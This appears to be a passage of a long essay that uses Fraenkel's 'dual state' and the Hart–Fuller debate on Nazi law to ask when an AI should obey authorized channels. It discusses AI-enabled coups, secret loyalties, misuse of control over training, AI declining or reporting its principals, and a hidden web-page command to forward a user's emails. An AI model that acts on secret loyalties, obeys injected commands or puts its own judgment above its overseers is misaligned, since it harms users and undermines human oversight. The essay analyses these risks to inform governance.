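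Radbruch decided this conflict in favour of the statute, unless its injustice reached an "intolerable" degree. He admitted that he could not draw this line more sharply. But he thought it perfectly clear that when lawmakers deliberately betray equality, which he considered the core of justice, they make no law at all. His examples were the statutes that treated human beings as subhuman, those by which the Nazi party claimed the whole state for itself, and those that threatened the same penalty, often death, for trivial and serious crimes alike. In November 1945 a court in Wiesbaden had already held that the statutes confiscating Jewish property were void from the moment they were enacted.

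The missionary's expulsion is a harder case. It was unjust, but hardly more so than many things Radbruch would have accepted as flawed law. His test also applies to statutes, and the Gestapo law of February 1936, on which the court relied, denied everyone an appeal. One could answer that a power to treat anyone as a political case betrays equality, because like cases no longer receive like treatment. Radbruch might have agreed, since he accused National Socialist law as a whole of abandoning the equal treatment of equals. But he also saw "frightful dangers for legal certainty" in denying the force of enacted statutes, and he wanted only a higher court or the legislature to have that power.

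Radbruch did not expect everyone who carried out the law to apply his test. Newspapers had reported that two executioner's assistants in Halle were sentenced to death after the war, one of them for taking part in 931 executions. Radbruch argued that an executioner's only duty is to carry out the sentence exactly, and that he need not check whether it is legal. This exception is surprisingly wide, given that the essay opens with the harm done by the principle "an order is an order".

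### Hart and the question of the source

The Oxford philosopher Hart (1958) gave the best-known positivist reply in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He called it naive to blame German submissiveness on the belief that a bad law can still be law. Liberal English reformers such as Jeremy Bentham had held the same belief. Hart thought Radbruch was wrong to assume that people ought to obey a rule if it is valid law. He treated validity and the duty to obey as separate questions, so a law could be valid and still "too evil to be obeyed".

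Hart used a pedigree test to find out what the law is and a content test to decide whether to follow it. He thought this was more candid because everyone understands the charge that a law is evil, whereas the claim that it is not law starts a philosophical argument.

The court decisions of the 1930s mostly support Hart against Radbruch's account of what went wrong. Fraenkel reports that when a Munich court punished a man twice for the same act of treason, its judges wrote that serious cases required an adequate sentence "regardless of all legal principles". A judge who believed that a law is a law would have stopped the second trial and annulled the missionary's expulsion. Radbruch's diagnosis fits 1933 better, when most lawyers accepted the Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act because both looked formally correct.

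The missionary's case is also difficult for positivism. Hart later wrote that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", a standard that officials share for identifying valid law. Dyzenhaus, in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, emphasises that judges have to accept this standard for the system to work. If German officials accepted statute as the source of law, the magistrate had exceeded his powers and his order was unlawful, even though no court would say so. If they accepted the will of the political leadership as the source, the order may have been valid.

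Officials disagreed about what made an order law. Oegg of the Reich Labour Court insisted on properly proclaimed legislation, but a Berlin labour court accepted an unpublished order because it bore Hitler's name, and the minister of justice demanded that Judge Kreyssig recognise the Führer's will. Göring's formula, that the law was the Führer's promulgated will, reconciled legislation with Hitler's will only when the two agreed. In the missionary's case, the statute conflicted with the magistrate's idea of state security, and presumably nobody had consulted Hitler.

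A positivist can answer that the source of law officials accept is a question of fact, to be settled by observing them. That is a fair answer for most countries, but in a dual state the observer may find that officials use two standards and switch from one to the other when a case becomes political.

Hart also held that anything called a legal system must at least consist of general rules, which cover kinds of action and many people. An order to expel one man is not such a rule, so it can be law only if some general rule authorises it. After March 1936 the only rule that could have authorised this order was roughly that officials may do whatever they think the security of the state requires. It is doubtful that anyone could break such a rule, and therefore doubtful that it is a rule.

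### Fuller and the rules that officials ignore

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the Harvard law professor Fuller (1958) thought that Hart should have asked how much of Nazi law was law before asking whether it was wicked.

Fuller imagined a selfish king whose word is the only law. The king forgets his own commands, so he often punishes people who obeyed him and rewards people who did not. Later he pays more attention, but mumbles his orders too vaguely for anyone to tell what he wants. Even for his own selfish purposes, he cannot govern by law until he makes his commands clear and acts on them. Fuller called such requirements the "inner morality of law". They concern how a ruler makes and applies rules, not what the rules demand.

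The Nazis violated these requirements in several ways. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had the SA leader Ernst Röhm and dozens of other Nazis shot. On 3 July the cabinet passed a law that approved the killings after the fact, without naming the dead. Fuller thought that a government willing to do this deprives all its laws of some of their meaning, because it can excuse any breach later. Fraenkel gives the earlier example of Marinus van der Lubbe's arson at the Reichstag. The crime carried only imprisonment when he committed it, and the regime introduced the death penalty for it afterwards.

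Fuller considered a secret statute the greatest of legal monstrosities. There were rumours of one that permitted the killings in the camps. He asked whether anyone would want post-war courts to search Hitler's files for unpublished laws before deciding what rights people had. Secret instructions could also change how officials applied any published law, so in a sense the meaning of every law was secret. Judges also ignored statutes, including Nazi ones, when they feared displeasing those above them.

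The missionary's expulsion fails on this last ground. The law on freedom of movement was public and clear enough for the court to apply it in December, but the magistrate did not follow it, and in March the court did not make him. Fuller could reach this conclusion without deciding whether expelling a missionary was wicked or whether the church conflict justified it.

He also thought that the existence of a legal system is a matter of degree, which suits the dual state better than a simple yes or no. But a single measure for a whole country would hide the variation within it, which Fraenkel found most important. A record company might have nearly complete legality while a missionary had almost none, in the same year and before courts of the same state.

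Fuller's approach is weaker against a well-drafted racial statute. In September 1935 the regime published a law that made sexual relations between Jews and "Aryans" a crime. It was general, it applied to future conduct, and people could find out what it forbade. Courts later stretched it, and Fuller could object to those rulings, but the statute itself would probably satisfy his principles. Hart said those principles were "unfortunately compatible with very great iniquity". As Dyzenhaus reads him, Fuller never denied that powerful people could use law for evil ends.

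| | The missionary's expulsion | A published racial statute |
|---|---|---|
| Radbruch | Unclear, perhaps flawed but valid | No law at all, because it deliberately betrays equality |
| Hart | Valid only if officials accepted the leadership's will as a source of law | Valid, but too evil to obey |
| Fuller | Fails as law, because officials ignored the published rules | Probably passes as law |

*Spirit Without Letter* argues that Nazi Germany is the wrong place to test Hart's and Fuller's theories, because what remained there was the "decaying form of an existing legal system". That is a good objection if the question is whether a wicked regime can build a legal system of its own. It matters less for the missionary, whose case depended on how far an old court could decay and still count as a source of law.

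### What a judge can do

Hart's advice works for a citizen, who can disobey an evil law and take the consequences. It is less clear how a judge should follow it, since a judge's job is to apply valid law. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, doubts that a judge can solve the problem by saying, "This law is valid but too unjust to apply". He remarks that if it were that easy, all philosophers of law would be positivists. Fuller thought the worst confusion of all was for judges to accept that a rule is law and then decline to apply it.

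Hart and Fuller argued about the case of a German soldier who made hostile remarks about Hitler to his wife during a short visit home in 1944. She reported him because she wanted to be rid of him. A court-martial sentenced him to death, but after a short imprisonment the authorities sent him back to the front. In 1949 a West German court found her guilty of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. Hart believed the court had declared the Nazi statutes void for immorality. He would have preferred an openly retroactive law against such informers, because everyone could then see which principle the country was sacrificing to punish her.

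H. O. Pappe soon pointed out that Hart had misreported the case. According to Dyzenhaus, the court in Bamberg found the statutes grossly unfair but did not hold that they violated natural law. It convicted the wife because she was not obliged to report her husband and had used the court-martial as her instrument. It thought the court-martial's judges had only applied the law.

In 1952 the Federal Supreme Court reasoned differently in a very similar case. The Nazi statute punished public remarks, but the court-martial had no good reason to treat a private talk between husband and wife as public, and the death sentence was disproportionate. The court-martial had given in to pressure to suppress criticism of the regime, so it had acted illegally even by the law of its own time. The Supreme Court needed no higher law to reach this conclusion, which supports Fuller.

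The wife in the 1952 case said she had trusted the court-martial to act legally. The Federal Supreme Court answered that people can rely on such trust in normal times, when independent judges protect liberty, but that ordinary Germans under the Nazis knew the authorities used courts for intimidation. The tribunal's official standing was therefore not enough for the excuse, which depended on what people knew about the tribunal.

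Dyzenhaus concludes that the court-martial had become part of the administrative machinery. He thinks judges have a duty to maintain the legal order, and that someone who aims to intimidate is no longer doing a judge's work. By this standard, the Prussian court was still acting as a court in December 1935, when it protected the Roma whom the police had expelled, but it failed to act as one three months later.

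In his work on other countries, Dyzenhaus wrote of "pockets of lawlessness" and of a "veneer of legality" over powers that law hardly limits. The Gestapo's own detentions took place in such a pocket. The missionary's appeal had a veneer of legality because the judges cited a statute and gave reasons, but they did not address whether the magistrate had a legal ground for the expulsion.

### Law and the murder of the Jews

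Kristen Rundle argued in *The impossibility of an exterminatory legality* (2009) that legal philosophers had given little or no thought to how Jews experienced Nazi law. Law shaped much of how they lived, she observed, but its role did not extend to the extermination programme. This fits Fuller's theory that governing by law means treating people as able to follow rules. A Jew in 1936 could read a cruel statute and work out how to avoid its penalties, but he could not comply with a plan to kill him.

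An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argues that law was central to the genocide, whose machinery "appropriated" law rather than replacing it. The official gazette printed the statutes, and trained jurists who thought they were working within a valid legal system enforced them. Green writes more generally in the *New York University Law Review* that law makes its own sort of immorality possible.

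Both accounts can be right about different stages. Published rules took away Jews' work, homes and property, and officials checked lists of prisoners against formal criteria before handing them to the police. The killing did not rest on a published statute. Rundle's distinction therefore seems sound, but it offers little reassurance, because regular offices had brought many of the victims to the stage where law no longer applied.

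### A higher justice in the service of the regime

Fraenkel quotes the Nazi party's programme for a new penal code, which had "no room for formal justice", meaning the correct application of rules. The party wanted substantive justice, meaning the right result. The argument that German officials should simply have cared less about the source of an order and more about its justice is therefore close to what the regime itself said.

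Fraenkel compared this with England in the 1630s under Archbishop Laud, when church courts punished people for failing to give to the poor. Laud also put the right result above the rules, but his courts at least enforced the duties of a religion. Fraenkel called the Third Reich "a theocracy without a god". The only good it recognised was the strength of the race. In January 1937 Hitler told the Reichstag that it was an error to think that law has value in itself or exists mainly to protect the individual. Hans Frank, the Nazi minister, said that law is "all that is useful to the German people". Radbruch warned in *Five Minutes of Legal Philosophy* (1945) that this idea lets rulers treat their private benefit as a public one.

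Officials did not let others judge for themselves whether an order's content qualified it as law. The Saxon administrative court denied a midwife a permit because it suspected her of being a Jehovah's Witness. It conceded that she had done nothing hostile to the state. But the judges wrote that if the state's orders ever conflicted with her reading of the Bible, she "would not hesitate to decide against the people and its leadership".

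Fraenkel explained the regime's idea of justice by distinguishing two kinds of natural law. Rational natural law comes from reason and applies to all human beings as equals, while communal natural law comes from the supposed instincts of a group and applies only within it. Nazi jurists rejected the rational kind as abstract and "Jewish" but embraced the communal kind, in which the ethnic community was the source of all law. On this view, people outside the community had no law to appeal to, and the state could treat them as enemies. Fraenkel therefore argued that communal natural law presupposed the prerogative state.

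The regime's lawyers also changed principles when it suited them. While Germany was rearming, they appealed to a universal principle, the equal rights of all states. After German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, they began to write that international law required racial and cultural kinship, a requirement that excluded the Soviet Union. But Germany signed a pact with the Soviet Union in 1939.

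Carl Schmitt gave the communal theory its most influential legal form. He distinguished three ways of thinking about law: as rules, as decisions, and as "concrete orders". A concrete order was a living community within the nation. Schmitt held that rules grow out of such communities and help maintain them. Taken literally, this view would let every orderly group govern itself.

Fraenkel asked who decided which groups were communities, and used the trade unions as his test case. The Nazis seized the unions in May 1933 and removed their Marxists and Jews, so the unions should then have qualified as communities. But Völtzer, a Nazi labour official, admitted that they continued the class struggle even under the new leadership. The regime let employers, craftsmen and the professions keep their own organizations but did not let workers do so. No rule explained this difference, which came from a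 political decision. Schmitt had once celebrated such decisions but now left them out of his account.

Hans Peter Ipsen, whose work Fraenkel considered among the best legal scholarship in Nazi Germany, wrote that everyone who approved of the National Socialist state could be sure it would fulfil their expectations. Fraenkel asked what those who did not approve could expect.

On the communal theory, the missionary's expulsion was good law because the magistrate had served the community as its leaders understood it, and the list of permitted grounds in an old statute was a mere formality. A strict pedigree test, which judges an order by its source rather than its content, would have protected the missionary better, because the magistrate would have had to identify the law that gave him his power.

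Fraenkel still thought the content of law mattered. He defended rational natural law because it also binds the ruler. One of its principles, which he took from Radbruch's writings before 1933, was that a sovereign who has made a law may not break it at will. The government could have changed the law on freedom of movement, but until it did, the missionary was entitled to rely on the existing law. He could have invoked this principle even though the authorities regarded him as an enemy, whereas a justice reserved for the community would have excluded him.

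Fraenkel's case for rational natural law is more practical than philosophical. He conceded that scholars had been refuting the doctrine for over a century, while people still demanded it as a matter of conscience. He also knew that Samuel Pufendorf had used it to support absolute monarchy and Jean-Jacques Rousseau to support radical democracy. But he was impressed that people risked their lives for it, as nobody did for the "laws of social development" in which Marxists believed.

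Even the regime's opponents disagreed about what this higher law required. The Jehovah's Witnesses rejected every worldly authority that competed with God's. The Confessing Church defended freedom of belief but, as a Lutheran church, did not oppose the destruction of the Rechtsstaat. In Fraenkel's reading, Marxists expected natural law to govern only after the class struggle ended.

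## What the dual state implies for an AI that trusts regular channels

Fraenkel wrote nothing about machines, so applying his theory to AI means drawing an inference from the conduct of German judges and officials. That inference holds only as far as AI systems resemble them. It concerns the rule of obeying any instruction that comes from an authorized principal through the prescribed procedure, regardless of the instruction's content.

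Even between honest parties, the rule leaves many questions open. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law on people who act for others to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction clearly comes from the user, but it does not settle when the agent must report back or whether it may hand work to others. Kolt also doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret, and if he is right, more depends on what an agent checks before it acts.

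Checking the source of an instruction keeps out impostors, but it doesn't catch genuine instructions obtained under pressure. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine to save his eyesight. After he is disrespectful to a guard, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine. A pharmacy system that confirmed the note with the doctor would discover the forgery. But if the warden had pressed the doctor into signing, the note would be genuine and the prisoner would still lose his sight. Most of Fraenkel's cases resemble this second version.

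### An arbitrary order through the proper channel

The registrar who refused the emigrated lawyer his birth certificate had no reason to doubt the source of his instructions. Statutes had set up the Gestapo, its message was authentic, and the Reichsgericht later confirmed that he had to follow it. Checking credentials more carefully would only have made him more confident.

Some courts said openly that only authority mattered. In the taxi association case, the police wanted S., a member of the executive committee, struck from the register. The highest Bavarian court considered it irrelevant whether S. was an enemy of the state, because the Reichstag Fire Decree had given the police the power to decide.

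An AI system that looked only at an order's source and procedure would have treated these three custody rulings alike, since all came from ordinary courts that decided such cases every week. Fraenkel cites two municipal court rulings from the same day. The court in Berlin-Lichterfelde held that exposing a child to Communist or atheist influences was reason enough to take it from its parents, while the court in Hamburg held that a mother's work as a prostitute was not. In 1938 another municipal court put several children in foster care after their father had kept them out of the Hitler Youth.

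### Decisions taken elsewhere

An official in a dual state may follow every step of a procedure without knowing who decided that it should apply. The appeal court in Karlsruhe once asked the chief prosecutor in Berlin whether his confiscation of trade union property was still in force. He was the right official to ask, but he did not know, and replied that he would first have to consult the legal department of the German Labour Front. Fraenkel adds that any division of responsibilities between party and state was made in unofficial orders that outsiders could not see and that Hitler could change at any time.

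An AI system in a government office would often be in the outsider's position. It might receive a case marked "security matter" and a special procedure for such cases. It could follow that procedure perfectly without learning who marked the case or why. The person who marks the cases would then hold what Fraenkel called jurisdiction over jurisdiction.

Sometimes an AI would not even receive an order to examine. German courts had a legal duty to speed up trials when the accused were in custody, but after Hitler barred the church cases from court, the judges had to postpone those trials. A system that managed the court's calendar would have had no order to refuse, only some cases that never came up.

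O'Keefe and colleagues show how a case could end up outside the courts without anyone deciding that it should. In their example, a prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. They then imagine that an AI agent runs the prison and deceives the medical staff in the same way. The prisoner cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. He also cannot sue the staff, because they were deceived, or the state, because it is immune in the example. In Germany the administration had to invoke Konflikt to take a damages claim away from the ordinary courts, but here replacing the warden with an AI agent would be enough to keep the claim out of court.

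### Routine work done well

The dual state also relied on people who never handled an abusive order. Fraenkel argued that the regime needed predictable administration to run a modern economy, and that the ordinary work of the courts helped disguise its arbitrary power. An AI system that issued birth certificates quickly and without errors for such a regime would serve both purposes.

This does not mean the system should stop. A strike by honest registrars would have hurt the people who needed certificates long before it hindered the Gestapo. Fraenkel kept practising in the German courts until 1938 because they could still help his clients.

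In a dual state, a thousand proper instructions from its principals give an AI system poor grounds for expecting the next one to be proper. Most of them concerned matters that the authorities had chosen to leave to the law, so the system can learn very little from them about what the same authorities will do in a case they consider political.

### An invented example

Suppose a government office sends an AI system 10,000 correctly signed orders in a year, and 100 of them are abusive. If the system checks only the source and the procedure, it will carry out all 10,000, which makes it right 99% of the time but means it stops none of the abusive orders.

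The AI could also check whether the person affected can appeal to someone independent of the office. Suppose this stops 80 of the abusive orders, but also 99 of the 9,900 proper ones, perhaps because nobody recorded the route of appeal.

| | Abusive orders stopped | Proper orders stopped | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and procedure only | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.0% |
| With the appeal check | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 98.8% |

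The system now stops 179 orders, and 80 of those stops (45%) are right. Its overall accuracy is slightly lower, because it makes 119 mistakes, up from 100. Anyone who chose between the two designs by accuracy would therefore remove the check.

That choice would treat a delayed permit and an unlawful detention as equally serious mistakes. The check delays 99 proper orders to prevent 80 abuses, so it is worth having if an abuse does more than about 1.25 times the harm of a needless delay. This is almost certainly true if stopping an order only means that another person looks at it. It may not be true if the order is to evacuate a building.

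The result also depends on how many orders are abusive. If only 10 in 10,000 were, the same check would stop 8 of them and about 100 proper orders, so only 7% of its stops would be right. If 1,000 were abusive, about 90% of its stops would be right. The check is mostly a nuisance in a well-run office and most useful in a bad one, but the signatures on the orders don't show which kind of office issued them.

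An average error rate can also hide who is harmed by the mistakes. If all 100 abusive orders are aimed at a minority that receives 200 orders a year, the simple rule is wrong half the time for that minority and never wrong for anyone else. German courts had a similar record, which is why a Jewish tenant could not trust them the way an "Aryan" employer could.

The figure of 80 assumes that the office does not know about the check. Once the office knows, it can set up an appeals board that always agrees with it and mention the board in every order. The check would then stop no abusive orders. The Chinese Communist Party answered a similar objection in 2018, when it provided a statute for its secret detentions and changed little else about them.

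### Why not simply judge the content?

Judging each order by its content is also risky. If a system ignores orders it considers unjust, a manipulator only has to persuade it that an order is unjust, which may be easier than forging a signature. The system may also be unable to check the manipulator's story. Fraenkel could go to the Berlin State Library and find the photograph that proved his client right, but an AI system often sees only the documents someone has chosen to give it.

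Many Germans judged the regime's measures by their content in 1933, and judged badly. Fraenkel writes that they approved of outlawing the Communist Party because they thought it necessary in the struggle against Communism. He quotes the trial scene in Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, where Bassanio asks the court to do a little wrong for the sake of a great right. Portia refuses because the decision would become a precedent for many errors. Anyone who had insisted on the correct form in February 1933 might at least have asked how long measures imposed "until further notice" would last.

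The regime itself preferred substance to form. Diener, a Nazi legal theorist, thought little of the old definition of treason, which required a violent attempt to overthrow the constitution. He wrote that in the new state every hostile attitude was treasonable. Under that definition, a judge could convict anyone whose opinions he disliked. The old requirement of violence would have protected people far better.

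These are good reasons not to let an AI system act on its own idea of justice, but they are weaker reasons not to let it decline an order. A registrar who refused to withhold a certificate would not have been taking over the government, and his superiors could still have found someone else to do it. A system that sends a doubtful order back for a second opinion assumes similarly little authority. If it is wrong to do so, the result is usually a delay, whereas mistakenly judging the office illegitimate and sabotaging it could be disastrous.

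### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a test that falls between checking an order's source and judging its morality. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever it expects its principal to gain after accounting for legal penalties. They care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on compensation for harm, and they think the case is strongest for AI that exercises government power. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that such agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before a government relies on them.

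O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to the values of AI developers, which many people distrust. In early 2024 Google's image generator, Gemini, depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple, although it would draw couples of other races. Critics concluded that the company was imposing its employees' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has sources most people accept and courts that can settle disputes about its meaning, whereas ethics has no such procedure.

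This would improve on the simple rule. A law-following system would have refused to expel the missionary in 1936, because the magistrate had none of the only grounds the law on freedom of movement allowed. It would also have had reason to refuse to take part in killing asylum patients, because Hitler's unpublished letter had not changed the law on homicide.

The birth certificate is a harder case. The statute required the registrar to issue it and a municipal court ordered him to, so at that point a law-following system would have issued it. But once the Reichsgericht had sided with the Gestapo, a system that accepted the highest court's interpretation of the law would have refused such certificates. If it had followed the statute and ignored the court, it would have been settling a legal dispute by itself, and one of the main reasons for choosing law over ethics was that courts exist to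 settle such disputes.

O'Keefe and colleagues partly guard against this. They claim only that law is the most legitimate source of values "in a republic", and they assume judicial review and an independent judiciary. They do not want law to be the only constraint, and note in a footnote that it can sometimes require immoral acts. Nazi Germany is therefore not a counterexample to their proposal, but it does show that a country can lose the conditions they assume while keeping most of its statutes, courts and judges. An AI system could then go on following the law without noticing that the reason for doing so had gone.

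They also acknowledge that current training methods cannot guarantee that a system will obey any particular set of constraints. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines such technical limits and the proposal's legal basis. Even a later report by 32 contributors (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*) calls the technology only "plausibly desirable".

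### Signs that a channel can be trusted

An AI system could look for evidence that the law still binds the people who give the orders. This requires less moral judgment than evaluating the content of the orders and is a more thorough check than verifying a signature.

Publication is the easiest sign to check. Requiring published authority would have exposed Hitler's letter about the asylums and the party order that let the Reich Press Leader dismiss an editor. The same requirement allowed Oegg of the Reich Labour Court to ignore a ban that had been announced only in the newspapers. But it would have missed the Reichstag Fire Decree and the Gestapo law, the two texts that did most to create the prerogative state, because both were published.

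Independent review is better evidence. Until 1935, Prussians could challenge orders of the political police in court, but by the end of March 1936 they usually could not. An AI that checked whether courts could review orders would have detected this change, even though the same officials kept signing the same forms. It would also have to check how the courts ruled, because a right of appeal means little if judges never find for the citizen. The order won't contain this information, so someone outside the office that sends the orders has to supply it.

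The most demanding sign is whether the authorities accept the rulings they lose. Fraenkel distinguishes a judgment, which stands once a court has given it, from a measure, which an authority can change whenever circumstances seem to require it. He cites Martin Niemöller, a leading pastor of the Confessing Church. In 1938 a court gave Niemöller a sentence he had already served while awaiting trial, but the Gestapo took him to a concentration camp. The Gestapo also confiscated the wages of Fraenkel's own clients days after the clients had won their case.

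This sign is hard to fake, because an authority can only produce it by losing a case and accepting the result. But it comes late, since someone has to win a case and suffer for it before anyone can see that the ruling did not protect them. The German authorities also did not publish such measures, so a system that relied on official records would have found judgments in favour of citizens and nothing about what happened next.

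None of these signs would prove that a particular order was proper, but they could help a system decide how much to trust a correct signature and when to ask for a second opinion. In the numerical example, they would be clues to whether the office sends 10 abusive orders a year or 1,000.

### When officials are not fully dependable

Fraenkel makes a remark on page 6 that is relevant to AI. He says that lip service to the law was useful to the Nazis in the transitional period, when "the army and the officialdom were not entirely dependable". If he was right, the regime kept up legal forms partly because its own staff might have hesitated to carry out openly lawless orders.

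Fraenkel gives no direct evidence of this motive, but the next page offers some support. After the killings of 30 June 1934, the cabinet passed a law declaring them legal. Fraenkel thought such a law would have been unnecessary by the time he wrote. He may have exaggerated the change. Hitler still signed a letter to authorize the killing of asylum patients, presumably because some of the people involved wanted a document they could point to.

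The reluctance of officials put a small burden on the regime. It had to produce decrees, statutes and letters, and these satisfied most officials.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for willing officials. Anyone who wanted to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, above all soldiers, but political and military leaders could in future replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. Davidson and his co-authors also warn that insiders at an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, and that a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. They think a very small group could take power this way even in an established democracy.

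O'Keefe and colleagues share the concern. They call a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny, because soldiers, police and civil servants can refuse to take part. Human officials also have to consider that they might go to prison for what they do. An AI henchman would not have to consider this for itself, only whether its actions could get its principal into trouble.

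An AI that strictly followed a rule to obey only authorized channels would refuse a conspirator who held no office, but it would obey a head of government who had come to office lawfully, as Hitler had. Such a leader would have even less need to appear to respect the law than the Nazis did, since the only legal formality that mattered would be the one the AI checked.

German history gives only a rough idea of how much protection would be lost. Most officials obeyed, most judges gave way, and few refused as Kreyssig did. That record suggests human disloyalty was a weak safeguard, but nobody can count the orders the regime never gave because it expected officials to refuse them. There may have been more of these in 1933 than in 1940.

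Governments could avoid the problem by keeping AI out of such posts. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on this, but they are sceptical because the public would lose the benefits of faster administration, governments may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might use AI in these posts anyway. If AI does take over this work, its conditions for obeying will partly replace those that soldiers and officials used to set.

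### Where the comparison breaks down

A company differs from a state because it cannot imprison people, its customers and employees can leave, and outside courts can hear complaints about it. Fraenkel's definition of a measure would cover nearly every instruction in a firm, since managers can change an internal policy or make an exception whenever they like. That discretion is too common, even in ordinary shops, to make a firm a prerogative state by itself. Most requests to an AI system are also harmless, such as correcting a spreadsheet, and don't need review by an independent court. The comparison is much closer when a government uses AI to decide about benefits, permits or detention.

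AI systems can also vary less than German officials did. Some German judges accepted Hitler's signature as enough, but a litigant had some chance of getting one like Oegg. If a government used copies of a single model in all its offices, they would probably all make the same decision. A refusal could then protect everyone, but compliance could leave people with no official who would refuse.

The biggest difference is that people can retrain an AI. The Ministry of Justice argued with Kreyssig for months and could retire him, but it could not change his mind. A developer can change a system that refuses, along with all its copies. This is partly an advantage, because a system may refuse for bad reasons and people need to be able to correct it. It also means any further check lasts only as long as the people who control training want to keep it.

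Training is a regular channel too. Someone with authority over it could approve an update that removes the appeal check, get the required signatures, and send the abusive orders the following week. A system that trusted the channel would have no reason to object to either the update or the orders. Control over training is the nearest thing in AI to jurisdiction over jurisdiction, and a system cannot protect itself against misuse of that control by examining orders more carefully. Preventing such misuse would require someone outside the developer's chain of command who could see the update and object to it.

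## What AI developers' rules say and how models behave

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published rules on the misuse of training in a document it calls a constitution. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the document as 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude. Anthropic released it on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training, so the text should shape Claude's behaviour as well as describe it.

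### Why Anthropic's official processes have the final say

Under the constitution, Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, which trains it; operators, who build products on it; and users, who talk to it. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. Safety here means only that people can oversee an AI and can correct, retrain or shut it down.

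Anthropic justifies this by pointing out that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight, not by claiming to be wiser than anyone else. It also thinks that an AI that chose a different overseer, or none, would already be behaving dangerously. This reasoning is close to legal positivism, and in practice it is a pedigree test, because Anthropic's authority rests on a social fact rather than on merit. The case for such a test is stronger for an AI than for a German judge, since nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether an AI's values are sound.

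Anthropic has the final say on oversight, but Claude may refuse a seriously unethical request, even from Anthropic, and explain why. It must not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself to another computer or resist retraining.

Claude could object and refuse as Judge Kreyssig did, but Kreyssig also reported one of Hitler's closest aides to a public prosecutor. Anthropic accepts that an AI could in principle be right to report grave wrongdoing to outsiders. For now, it wants Claude to rule this out unless Claude's principals have authorized it, because Anthropic does not trust Claude's judgement enough and a false accusation could do great harm. Kreyssig never heard back from the prosecutor, so his case doesn't show that following this restriction in 1940 would have led to more deaths.

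### Stolen models and extreme misconduct

Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has taken over the normal chain of authority. Anthropic's examples are someone who has stolen the model and an employee who is training it without permission. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone or resist being shut down. This is also a pedigree test, and the warden who forged a doctor's note would fail it.

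Anthropic extends the same instruction to its own official processes if they engage in "extreme misconduct". This is a content test, and it is unusual for a company to write one about itself. Like Radbruch's limit on unjust statutes, it does not cover ordinary abuses. It would cover killing asylum patients on any reading, but probably not withholding one birth certificate.

Claude also has to notice the misconduct. Someone who approved a harmful update through the proper procedure could split it into steps that each looked routine, and Claude might see only one. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to keep its official channels from misusing Claude, and that it wants to make these mechanisms easier for outsiders to trust.

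### How Claude should judge legitimacy

A separate part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with people who try to gain or keep power illegitimately. Anthropic shares the worry that AI could replace the people whose refusal might stop such an attempt. It wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should look at process, accountability and transparency. Process concerns whether people gained the power by methods widely accepted as fair, or by fraud, coercion or getting around the constitution. Accountability concerns whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it. Transparency concerns whether the people who hold it act openly.

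These questions would have had fairly clear answers in Nazi Germany. The Enabling Act fails on process because the regime got its majority by intimidating deputies and keeping some of them out. The Gestapo law of February 1936 does well enough on transparency but fails on accountability, and Hitler's letter on the asylums fails on both.

This test examines the power behind an order, so it is neither a pedigree test nor a content test in the usual sense. Claude can also keep caring about checks and balances when the law stops requiring them. O'Keefe and colleagues' law-following AI would have more trouble in that situation.

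Claude may miss an abusive order because such orders rarely look like attempts to seize power. Suppose a registry office, as the operator, instructs Claude to put any application marked "security" on hold. Claude should normally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one, and should become more suspicious as the possible harm grows. Putting a form on hold looks harmless, and security is a plausible reason.

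Some protections for users would still apply. An operator cannot stop Claude from telling people what it can't help them with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The emigrated lawyer would at least have learned that his application would not succeed. Operators also cannot use Claude for clearly illegal actions against users, such as illegal discrimination. But that rule would have protected a German Jew less each year, as more discrimination became legal.

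### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the behaviour it wants in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. A user can override the default policy against abuse by asking the model to insult him for fun, but neither a user nor a developer who builds a product on the model can override the safety rules, for example to get help with a bomb.

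The level of authority mostly depends on the type of message. Instructions from OpenAI rank above those from developers, which rank above those from users. Text that the model reads, such as a web page or an attached file, has no authority by default. If a hotel's website contains a hidden command to forward the user's emails, the model should treat the command as information about the website. An AI that browses the internet could hardly do without this kind of pedigree test.

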